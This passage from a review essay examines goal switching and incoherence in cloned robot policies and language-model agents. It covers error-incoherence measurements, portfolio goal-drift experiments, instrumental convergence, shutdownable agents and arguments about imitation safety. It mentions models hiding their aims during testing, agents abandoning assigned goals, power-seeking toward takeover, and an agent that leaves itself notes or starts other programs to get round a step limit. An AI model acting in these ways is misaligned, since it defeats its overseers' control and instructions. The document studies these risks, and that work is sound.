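| 1.5 | 13.0% | 16.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

Without disturbance, executing whole chunks worked better than choosing at every step, even when the choices were made with the method. When the disturbance was large, reacting quickly mattered more. The extra samples raised the computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds per decision.

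Large robot models are slow enough that the robot has to keep moving while they compute. Black and colleagues designed real-time chunking for this case. If computing a new chunk takes six steps, the robot will carry out six actions of the old chunk in the meantime. The method fixes those six in the new chunk and has the model fill in the rest to fit, much as an image generator fills a hole in a picture. Fixing only these first few actions was often too weak a constraint, and the new chunk could still change strategy, so the method also pulls the following actions toward the old plan, more weakly the further ahead they lie.

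The comparison covered 12 simulated tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. The recorded runs for each task came from six trained expert policies, with the policy changing from run to run, so the data probably contained different ways of doing the same task. Averaging successive chunks did badly even without delays, as one would expect if those ways conflicted. Real-time chunking did better than Bidirectional Decoding, and its lead grew as the delay increased.

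They also ran 480 trials on six real tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle and making a bed. Real-time chunking got the most done per unit of time at every delay, and adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow it down. With 100 or 200 milliseconds added, averaging made the arms shake so much that it triggered the robot's safety stop. Real-time chunking raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, while Bidirectional Decoding took 2.3 times as long as real-time chunking. None of these measures counts changes of strategy, so some of the gain may come simply from smoother movement.

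Another approach changes the noise. *WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts each new chunk near the previous one, or near the policy's own earlier forecast of the new one, and adds a limited amount of noise. The new chunk stays close to the old strategy when there is little noise, and more noise gives the policy more freedom to choose another. In a small navigation task where the demonstrators passed above or below two obstacles, an ordinary policy flipped between the two routes, while the WarmPrior policy kept to one route within each run and used both across runs.

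They also tested their policies with chunks of one action. On a two-armed transport task with recordings from several people, the ordinary policy's success rate fell from 23.3 to 1.3 percent. Starting the generation of each action near the previous action recovered most of the loss across their tasks. Part of the improvement probably doesn't come from commitment, because a better starting point also makes it easier for the network to turn noise into an action.

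Other recent methods change the training. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) adapts the policy to the delay between chunks, which adds no computing time while the robot is moving. *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) makes each chunk depend on the previous one. The robot moved more smoothly but succeeded about as often as before, so jerky transitions between chunks don't necessarily cause failures.

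### Seconds and projects

The model that Black and colleagues used predicts 50 actions, 20 milliseconds apart, which make up one second of movement, and it often executes only half of them. In almost all of these tests, the options were also different ways to reach the same goal. In Push-T, for example, the demonstrators all wanted the block on the target, whichever way they turned it.

A proficient Minecraft player needs about 50 seconds to make a crafting table. A policy that commits to one-second chunks of actions would make 50 separate choices in that time. If nothing on the screen showed which of two equally common projects was under way, the policy would have a 2⁻⁴⁹ chance of keeping to the same one throughout. The screen usually offers some evidence, such as the wood already collected, but that evidence comes from the state of the game, not from the chunks.

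Linking each chunk of actions to the previous one can keep a movement consistent for longer than a second. But these methods compare only planned movements. When a robot has put down a cup and its arm is at rest, the old plan contains little that favors fetching the next cup over folding a towel. A latent plan or a written goal can specify which task to do next if it is kept long enough.

Tests with several objects can hide this problem. Chi and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy in a simulated kitchen, using recordings in which people completed four tasks in arbitrary order. Both versions of the policy handled four or more objects in at least 96 percent of runs. The score counted objects in any order, so a policy that picked its next object at random after finishing each one could score as well as one that followed a plan for the whole run.

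## Is a policy with incoherent goals harder to predict?

Goal incoherence is behavior over time that no single goal explains, and goal switching is one cause of it. Whether it makes a policy harder to predict depends on whether the forecast covers many runs or one. In the corridor, a perfect memoryless clone ends half of its runs on each side, as the demonstrators do, but an observer has only a 50% chance of guessing its next step.

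The overall share of runs with a given outcome can be much easier to forecast than the outcome of a single run. If each of 1,000 runs is equally likely to end on the left or the right, the number ending on the left will be between 469 and 531 about 95 percent of the time. An observer can therefore forecast the share to within about three percentage points and still mispredict about half of the individual runs.

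Before a run starts, a policy that picks a goal at random and keeps it is as hard to predict as one that keeps switching goals. During the run, the policy that keeps its goal becomes easier to predict. For example, once a car with a fixed destination has turned toward one of two exits, an observer can predict the rest of its route. If the car instead picks its destination again at random at every junction, it is as hard to predict at the tenth junction as at the first.

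Incoherent behavior can also be regular enough to predict. An agent that always hits a tree three times and then leaves to pick a flower doesn't seem to want either the wood or the flower consistently, but an observer could predict what it will do after watching it twice. A good poker player is harder to predict despite having a single goal, because they vary their bets on purpose to avoid losing money.

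### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a measure that compares repeated runs of the same task. Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs and not from a consistent mistake:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their average. For a question with four options, we can write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If the right answer is A, its list is (1, 0, 0, 0). The table shows a few cases.

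| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A in 90 percent of runs, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The first model always makes the same mistake, so none of its error is variance. The second makes different mistakes from run to run but scores only 0.33, because it consistently misses the right answer, which counts as bias in the formula.

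The model in the last row only ever gives one wrong answer, yet it has the highest score in the table. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its error incoherence on that question equals the share of runs it gets right. A high score can therefore mean either that a model's mistakes differ from one another or that it makes the same mistake rarely.

For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues replace squared distances with Kullback–Leibler divergences, and they report similar patterns with both versions.

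### The models, the tasks and the repeated runs

Hägele and colleagues did the work in the summer of 2025 with three leading reasoning models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and with the openly available Qwen3 family. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They used four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions.
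- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result.
- Questions about a model's attitude to its own safety, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.
- An artificial task in which small networks imitate an optimizer.

Each model answered every question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the prompt used ten different sets of worked examples, and each model answered three times per set. The three leading models gave a probability for every option, so their answers could reflect uncertainty without changing from run to run. On SWE-bench, each model attempted all 500 problems 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per attempt. In a check with 100 answers per question, the overall averages settled after about 30 answers, but the values for single questions did not necessarily settle by then.

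### Longer reasoning

The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that error incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer on average. The same was true on SWE-bench for problems on which the model took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt, but they picked this example because it was among the most variable.

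Models reason longer on harder questions, so this comparison mixes the effects of length and difficulty. To separate them, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at their median length. Error incoherence was again much higher in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same in both.

Error incoherence can change while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy doesn't show how errors are spread across questions and attempts. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each. In short attempts, it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its accuracy is 50 percent and its error incoherence is 0. If it gets each question right half the time in long attempts, its accuracy is still 50 percent, but its error incoherence is 0.5.

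They also raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how long a model may think. This improved accuracy, and it slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question lowered incoherence more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. A robot or a software agent usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't repeat the same moment.

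### Larger models

The results on model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, which they measured by the length of reasoning from the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters). Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors were also less incoherent, but on the hardest, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size. The researchers describe this rise as noisy. The pattern was similar on GPQA and for the Gemma 3 family, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

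Bias fell with model size at a similar rate for all questions, while variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones. Part of this may follow from the definition of incoherence. A small model that fails a hard question in the same way every time has an incoherence score of 0 on that question. A larger model that solves it in 40 percent of runs and makes the same mistake in the rest scores 0.4, although it has only improved.

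The abstract emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, calls the claim about size basically false. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship as inconsistent, which seems right. The two settings where incoherence clearly rose with size were a survey of people's opinions, taken from a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, and the artificial task.

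### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The artificial task is the most relevant to imitation because it is behavior cloning with a computer program as the demonstrator. The program starts at a random point in a four-dimensional space and moves downhill in small steps of equal length toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The bowl is 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another, which makes the path harder to follow. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of these paths, each 4,096 steps long. They trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to take the current position as a string of digits and output the next step in the same form.

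After training, each network started from 4,096 positions and took 2,048 steps on its own. It was a memoryless policy that received only its current position. Larger networks followed the program's path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Error incoherence also rose during each run. For the smaller networks, incoherence leveled off earlier and at a lower value, because they lost the path and stopped making progress.

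"Variance" has a different meaning in this task than in the others, because here it measures variation across starting positions. The networks always wrote the most probable digit, so a second run from the same position would have been identical. If the starting positions surround the lowest point evenly, a network that never moved would have almost no bias, because its final positions would average to the lowest point. Low bias in this task is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the objective.

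The demonstrator also had only one goal, so a perfect clone would have made no errors of either kind. Under conflicting goals, a perfect memoryless clone can still abandon a goal halfway. To test this, half of the recorded paths could lead to one low point and half to another, and the networks could sample their digits instead of always taking the most probable one. If the larger networks came closer to the recorded probabilities and still turned back between the two points, poor fitting could not explain the turning back.

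### Does the measure match the word?

The critical post also objects that error incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 1, although it makes hardly any errors. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

The researchers accepted part of this. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", but a later version of the paper calls it "error-incoherence". Goal switching happens within a single run, but one of the researchers added in an online discussion of the post that they had measured only whether errors are consistent between runs, and had not studied whether the errors within a run resemble one another.

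They defended the measure. They agreed that the broken model counts as coherent, but they were asking how very capable models fail, and they consider low bias in those models good news. They argued that such a model would pursue an unintended goal inconsistently across runs, unless its training had rewarded that goal. To the objection that AI companies are already working hard to make models coherent over long tasks, they replied that companies work to reduce total error, which doesn't particularly favor reducing either bias or variance.

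Another dispute concerned models that hide their aims during testing. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" paper more or less assumes such models away. The researchers replied that such a model would reach the same unwanted outcome consistently, so its failures would appear as bias. That is true only if the tests bring out the behavior in most runs. By the arithmetic in the table, a model that does the same harmful thing in one run out of ten has an error incoherence of 0.9, so someone who looked only at the score might mistake deliberate behavior for an accident.

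Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, makes a different point, which is that consistency can only be judged against a known right answer. Kinne worries most about models whose answers stay consistent with one another while drifting away from the facts. The measure would record this as bias if somebody had the correct answers, but in open-ended work there is often nobody who does. Hägele and colleagues name the need for well-defined targets as a limit of their method. (Kinne has a commercial interest here, as the founder of a company with a method for detecting this kind of drift.)

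### Length and difficulty

A separate criticism is that the experiments don't show why longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors. Harder questions take longer and produce more mistakes. Unless consistent mistakes increase at least as fast as scattered ones, the share of error due to variance will rise with difficulty, even if the length of the reasoning has no effect.

Splitting the attempts at each question by length controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but the way the questions are built could still explain why longer attempts end in more varied answers. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. In that case, the result would be little evidence about the models.

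The reasoning budgets come closest to a real experiment on reasoning length, because the researchers set them. Larger budgets went with slightly less error incoherence for most models, whereas longer reasoning went with more incoherence when the models chose how long to reason. Long reasoning may therefore be a result of the model's uncertainty rather than its cause. But a larger budget may also help in other ways, such as by giving the model room to check its work. Hägele and colleagues suspect this but say they did not investigate the mechanism.

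### What the study does not test

*The Hot Mess of AI* doesn't test whether conflicting goals in the training data make a policy switch goals. It studies language models that answer questions and repair software, not policies that imitate people with opposed aims. Language models are first trained to imitate text written by many people, but the study did not vary the mix of people. Nearly every task also had one fixed target, and nobody recorded whether a model dropped one aim for another.

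Error incoherence can rate a policy that always abandons its goal as more coherent than one that never does. Suppose two Minecraft agents are told to collect wood. The first starts chopping in every run but always leaves for a flower before the tree breaks. It never brings back wood, so its error incoherence is 0, the score for perfect coherence. The second picks wood or flowers at random at the start of each run and always finishes what it started. It brings back wood in half of its runs, so it scores 0.5.

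*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post, argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. A model may lose track of its goal during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the facts and weigh them badly. The post predicts that losing track of the goal causes most of the rise with length, and proposes repeating the goal just before the model's decision to see whether the mistake disappears. It reports no results, but the test would help distinguish forgotten goals from other errors.

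### Goal drift in language-model agents

Studies of goal drift measure abandoned goals more directly. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The instructions set one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the simulation supplied reasons to pursue another, such as profit. No stock served both goals, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

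They first ran each agent without pressure as a baseline. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, its drift score was 0.2. This subtraction serves the same purpose as subtracting people's own rate of unexplained departures when counting a clone's goal switches.

In one test, the agents received emails from unhappy investors and news of successful competitors for 30 simulated quarters, but were never told to change their goal. All four models drifted when their goal was simply stated. When the assigned goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. A firmer instruction to ignore everything except the assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

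In another test, the agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues call this "goal switching", but here the switch is the correct behavior, and an agent fails if it continues with the old goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the change, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. All the agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones, so they often only half-completed the change of goal.

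Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the agent's context with one token repeated many times produced little drift, so distance from the original instruction is probably not the main cause. Replacing the agent's own earlier messages with random text produced more drift as the number of such messages grew. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their past behavior, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. A history-conditioned clone does something similar when it treats its own actions as evidence of its goal. This helps the clone keep pursuing a fixed goal but becomes a problem once the goal should change.

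In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the agent's current holdings at each step, so an agent that drifted and then recovered could return to a score of zero. Under pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

The newer models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had instructions to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then maximize profit, and a newer model replaced it ten steps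 after the change was due. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal in this version. The other models mostly bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal in the instructions halfway through a run. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Models very rarely mixed the two goals. How well a model followed instructions in a simpler test was a poor predictor of how it behaved in these experiments, since Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test and still drifted in several others.

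These agents received their goals in writing, and the pressure on them was unusually blunt, so the results don't show how often a policy cloned from people with conflicting aims would switch goals. The effect of inherited behavior also depended heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first and pressed them to go by medical need instead. Drift in that setting means disobeying the instruction, and many people would prefer that the agent disobey.

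The studies suggest that an observer could predict some goal changes from the record of a run. An agent with a long history of buying one kind of stock is likely to keep buying it, whatever its current instructions. But when models took over runs from GPT-4o mini, most varied a lot from one run to the next, even though they inherited the same record. Small differences in the later messages and the stocks on offer were apparently enough to determine whether an agent recovered its goal.

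## Does incoherence make an agent safer?

Goal incoherence makes an agent less likely to complete a long harmful plan but more likely to leave a task dangerously half done. It is also a poor safeguard, because developers remove it when they make an agent useful for long tasks.

### Why dropping goals could help

Some harms require many steps toward one goal. An agent that set out to take over a company's computer network would have to find a weakness, get in, gain wider access and avoid being noticed, perhaps for weeks. If it kept dropping this goal for others, it would probably never finish.

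Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of dropping its goal at each step and never resumes a goal it has dropped. It completes a five-step errand 77 percent of the time but a 100-step plan only 0.6 percent of the time. Such an agent could be fairly useful for short tasks while posing almost no danger from long plans.

The protection is weaker if the agent gets many attempts. With 1,000 independent attempts at the 100-step plan, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent. If the agent's owner wants it to complete useful 100-step tasks 90 percent of the time, the agent can drop its goal on only about 0.1 percent of steps. It would then complete harmful plans of that length just as often.

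Incoherence can prevent an agent from carrying out a harmful goal only if it occurs within a run. An agent that picks a goal at random at the start of each run and keeps it is inconsistent from run to run, but it can still carry out whatever goal it picked.

### A survey about intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein argued in a 2023 essay that fears of an AI takeover rest on the untested assumption that a very intelligent machine would also pursue one goal more consistently than any person or organization. He proposed instead that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, and tested this with a small survey.

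Sohl-Dickstein's participants were 14 acquaintances who held or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them compiled a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well a single fixed set of goals explains an entity's behavior. Nobody ranked the entities by both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

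He then averaged the rankings. Among living creatures, among institutions and among machine-learning models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The raters considered the models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that failures of advanced AI would probably look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. He also expected them to be less surprising, since an incoherent system would show its faults throughout development, whereas a coherent one might cooperate until its goal conflicted with people's interests. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

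### What the survey can show

The survey measured impressions, and its raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Some may have ranked simplicity instead of coherence. An oak tree does few things, while a rat does many different things in many places, so the rat may look less coherent even if it is better at getting what it needs.

The choice of entries could also have produced part of the pattern. Suppose half of all organizations are intelligent and half are coherent, with no connection between the two, and an organization becomes well known if it is at least one of these. Then on a list of well-known organizations, half of the intelligent ones and all of the unintelligent ones will be coherent. The list will show a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence that doesn't exist among organizations in general. This objection applies less clearly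 to the animals.

Other critics accepted that capable systems might be incoherent but denied that this makes them safe. People are inconsistent and often sabotage themselves, yet they build roads and helicopters, and the survival of gorillas depends on what people do. On this view, the danger depends on how much a system can influence the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a perfectly coherent machine could be dangerous. But it doesn't show that an agent that keeps switching goals is dangerous, because it assumes a system that is already good at achieving outcomes, and frequent switching prevents that.

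Some critics therefore proposed multiplying intelligence by coherence to get a rough measure of competence. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar possibility himself. If a system's raw ability rises from 10 to 100 while the share it applies coherently falls from 80 to 40 percent, its effective ability still rises from 8 to 40. Developers select for something like this product because customers pay for completed work. The survey and the 2026 measurements of error incoherence, which compare answers between runs, give little evidence about whether the product rises or falls.

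### Different ends, same first steps

People with opposed goals often need the same things first. Someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to build a casino both start by raising money. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that agents with different final goals will often share intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

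In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the idea precise by drawing an agent's goals at random, with no outcome favored in advance. Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes X and Y, and another leads only to Z. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so the agent prefers the first door with probability 2/3. More generally, agents with random goals tend to favor options that keep more outcomes available.

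Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the claim may not predict much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example, whether a boat or a truck is more useful depends on whether someone wants to cross a lake or move gravel. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost total power, because that would serve nearly any goal.

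Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe need the much stronger claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal argument nor a prominent mathematical one establishes this claim.

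These arguments concern agents that choose means to an end, and Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Extending them to clones of people with mixed goals is an inference. A clone gathers wood if the people in its data did, without needing to work out that wood is useful. Suppose players with ten different projects all gather wood 90 percent of the time when they have an empty inventory and are facing a tree. The clone then does so 90 percent of the time too, even if its project is redrawn at every step. Its actions become inconsistent only when it has the wood and the projects call for different actions.

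A clone could therefore reliably gather resources even if its final goals remain inconsistent. The extent to which this happens in practice is unclear. The Minecraft clone in Video PreTraining chopped trees but rarely made a crafting table, which most projects need. A policy can still fail at a step that many goals share if it lacks the skill for it.

Imitation also limits how much a clone gathers. Under the conditions of the theorem about average visits, a perfect memoryless clone collects as much wood per run, on average, as the demonstrators. A clone of people who wanted ordinary amounts of money would seek ordinary amounts, far from the catastrophic pursuit that Thorstad discusses. This limit no longer applies if developers later reward the agent for collecting more or start it in situations unlike those in the recordings.

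When different goals share the same first steps, an agent's behavior is also harder to interpret. An observer who sees an agent gathering money can't tell from this what the money is for, or whether the agent will still have the same goal tomorrow.

### Are capable agents pushed toward coherence?

Some researchers expect incoherence to disappear by itself as agents become more capable, because it causes avoidable losses. The usual illustration is a money pump, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps, it has the item it started with and three cents less. Someone could repeat this until the agent had no money left.

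Writers on AI safety often concluded from such examples that advanced agents will act as if they maximize expected utility. They argued that any other agent risks following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would avoid such strategies. Several said that mathematical theorems prove the first of these claims.

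Thornley denied this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the most cited theorem, that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

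Thornley thinks an agent could reasonably violate completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the person were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

An agent with such a gap can lose money. It could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley's answer is that the agent should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

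The rule depends on a record of past options. A memoryless clone can follow it only if its surroundings show which options it turned down. Otherwise, Thornley's defense of incomplete preferences doesn't protect the clone.

Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money-pump arguments, objected to the rule in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that once the egg and the dollar are no longer on offer, the agent has no reason to care that it could have had them. He added that an agent could also avoid the loss by having complete preferences, so avoiding the loss is not in itself a reason to adopt the rule. Thornley replied that he was asking how advanced agents will behave, not what rationality requires.

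Other participants doubted that agents face much pressure to be coherent. They asked who would bother to money-pump an AI, and pointed out that working out a preference between every pair of options takes a lot of computation. A defender of the coherence argument answered that nobody expects perfect coherence, only enough that people can't rely on agents' incoherence to shut them down.

The dispute has continued in more technical work. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves until their preferences are complete. On the other side, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to show that such agents need not follow dominated strategies.

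A preferential gap is different from goal switching. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes creating gaps on purpose, by training an agent to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, so that it has no preference about when it shuts down. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, and argues that this keeps it both useful and willing to shut down. Such an agent could pursue a task steadily for as long as it runs. Its designers chose the one matter on which it lacks a preference, whereas a clone drops goals wherever its data conflict.

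An agent that walks back and forth wastes time and energy even if no adversary exploits it. Behavior cloning doesn't penalize this waste, and the corridor clone that keeps turning back has the lowest loss a memoryless policy can achieve. If a developer instead rewarded completed crossings, training would favor an agent that never turned back. An ordinary reward for finished work can therefore push an agent toward keeping a goal, even if no theorem shows that capable agents must maximize expected utility.

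### Is an imitator safe because it imitates people?

Another argument for the safety of clones is that they resemble people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor copy of a person. Training that makes the imitator harder to tell apart from people should therefore make this outcome less likely.

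David Krueger's earlier post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), gives a reason for doubt. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to copy them should learn something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the one they use. For example, a person might plan only a few weeks ahead, while the model learns a simpler version with no time limit. The model could then seek resources or other intermediate goals that the person would not have pursued.

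Krueger raised this as a concern but said he was very unsure how much it matters. He noted that small mistakes in copying people may be harmless, and that developers could rule out planners by restricting the kinds of model they train.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data count against such a planner. Even very careful human work looks nothing like the behavior of an agent that first takes over the world to make sure of success, so a capable model should be able to distinguish the two. A model that copied people in most situations and planned without limits in a few would also be more complicated than one that copied people throughout. This is a good answer for situations like those in the data. It is less convincing for situations that no one has ever been in. A reader in the online discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* objected that nobody has data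 on what people would do with total power, and that some would surely abuse it. (The same reader still thought imitation was likely to be safe, but because it probably won't give an AI such power.)

Paul Christiano raises a more practical problem in *Against mimicry*. A machine usually can't copy a person exactly, which complicates the idea that a copycat is safe because it never does anything its user wouldn't do. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully in 95 percent of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures of similarity, the robot resembles the person most if it fails every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks that slowly.

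None of these arguments depends on goal switching, but goal switching weakens the argument from resemblance. Even a perfect memoryless clone can start one person's task and finish another's, so over a whole run it can do something that no person in the data did.

Krueger's concern could also apply to a policy with mixed goals. The policy might learn to plan well toward each goal but still switch between them, which would limit what it achieved. If later training made it pursue only one goal, it would keep its planning skill without that limit.

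### Safety that disappears with usefulness

Developers have several reasons to want an agent that finishes what it starts, and goal inputs, latent plans and reinforcement learning all help produce one.

Evidence that a behavior prior wanders is therefore a poor guide to how the finished agent will behave, as the Minecraft clone's progress under rewards showed. Cohen and Hutter make a similar distinction. They consider imitators probably safe but see a serious risk of extinction from agents trained to plan over long periods and to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to treat the two separately. That separation is harder when one system begins as an imitator and then learns from rewards.

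Developers who want an agent that can't complete long plans can limit it more directly than by making it incoherent. An agent that drops its goal on 5 percent of steps fails 23 percent of five-step errands and still completes 0.6 percent of 100-step plans. An agent that never dropped its goal, but had to stop after 20 steps until a person approved more, would complete every five-step errand and no 100-step plan without approval. A deliberate limit can thus be safer than random failures and interfere less with short errands. The limit would also have to prevent the agent from leaving itself notes or starting other programs that continue the plan, because otherwise it could complete a long plan 20 steps at a time.

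### Harm by pursuit and harm by abandonment

The harm discussed so far comes from an agent that pursues a harmful goal until it succeeds. An agent can also do harm by abandoning a harmless goal at the wrong moment.

A hypothetical kitchen robot is trained to imitate people who cook and people who tidy up. It puts a pan of oil on the stove to fry potatoes, then notices dirty plates in the next room and goes to clear them. The oil overheats and catches fire. Nobody in the recordings left a pan unattended, because the cooks stayed with theirs and the people tidying up had nothing on the stove. Neither goal was dangerous, but the robot caused a fire by switching from one to the other partway through.

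Other tasks are dangerous to leave half done too. A car with half its wheel nuts removed is less safe than one nobody has touched, and a company is worse off if its software agent has deleted the old copy of its records before finishing the new one.

Goal switching affects the two kinds of harm in opposite directions. Suppose the oil needs attention for 20 steps, and the agent does not return once it drops a goal:

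| Chance of dropping the goal at each step | Completes a harmful 100-step plan | Leaves the hot oil unattended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% |
| 1% | 37% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 64% |

These numbers assume the agent has already started each task. A clone of ordinary cooks may never start a harmful 100-step plan, but it would often heat oil. Goal switching would therefore make kitchen fires more likely while protecting against a plan the agent is unlikely to start. If an agent sometimes pursues a very harmful goal, goal switching could make it safer overall, because a successful harmful plan might do far more damage than a kitchen fire.

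Sohl-Dickstein's comparison with industrial accidents fits well when an agent causes harm by abandoning a task, but such accidents can be large, depending on what the agent controls. A robot that walks away from a stove endangers one house, while an agent that abandons a repair to a power grid could leave a city without electricity.

Designers can reduce these accidents without making the agent persistent in everything. They can order the steps so that stopping at any point is safe, for example by having the software agent check the new copy of the records before deleting the old one. They can also add safeguards, such as a stove that switches itself off when nobody is near, or make the agent persistent only during the dangerous steps. If the agent with a 5 percent chance of dropping its goal at each step never did so while the oil was hot, it would no longer leave the pan unattended. Even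 if the agent also held its goal for 20 steps of a harmful 100-step plan, the plan would succeed only 1.7 percent of the time, up from 0.6 percent.

The agent would still need to respond to new information during that stretch. If a child reached for the pan, it should stop frying and move the pan out of reach, and if someone told it to shut down, it should turn off the heat first.
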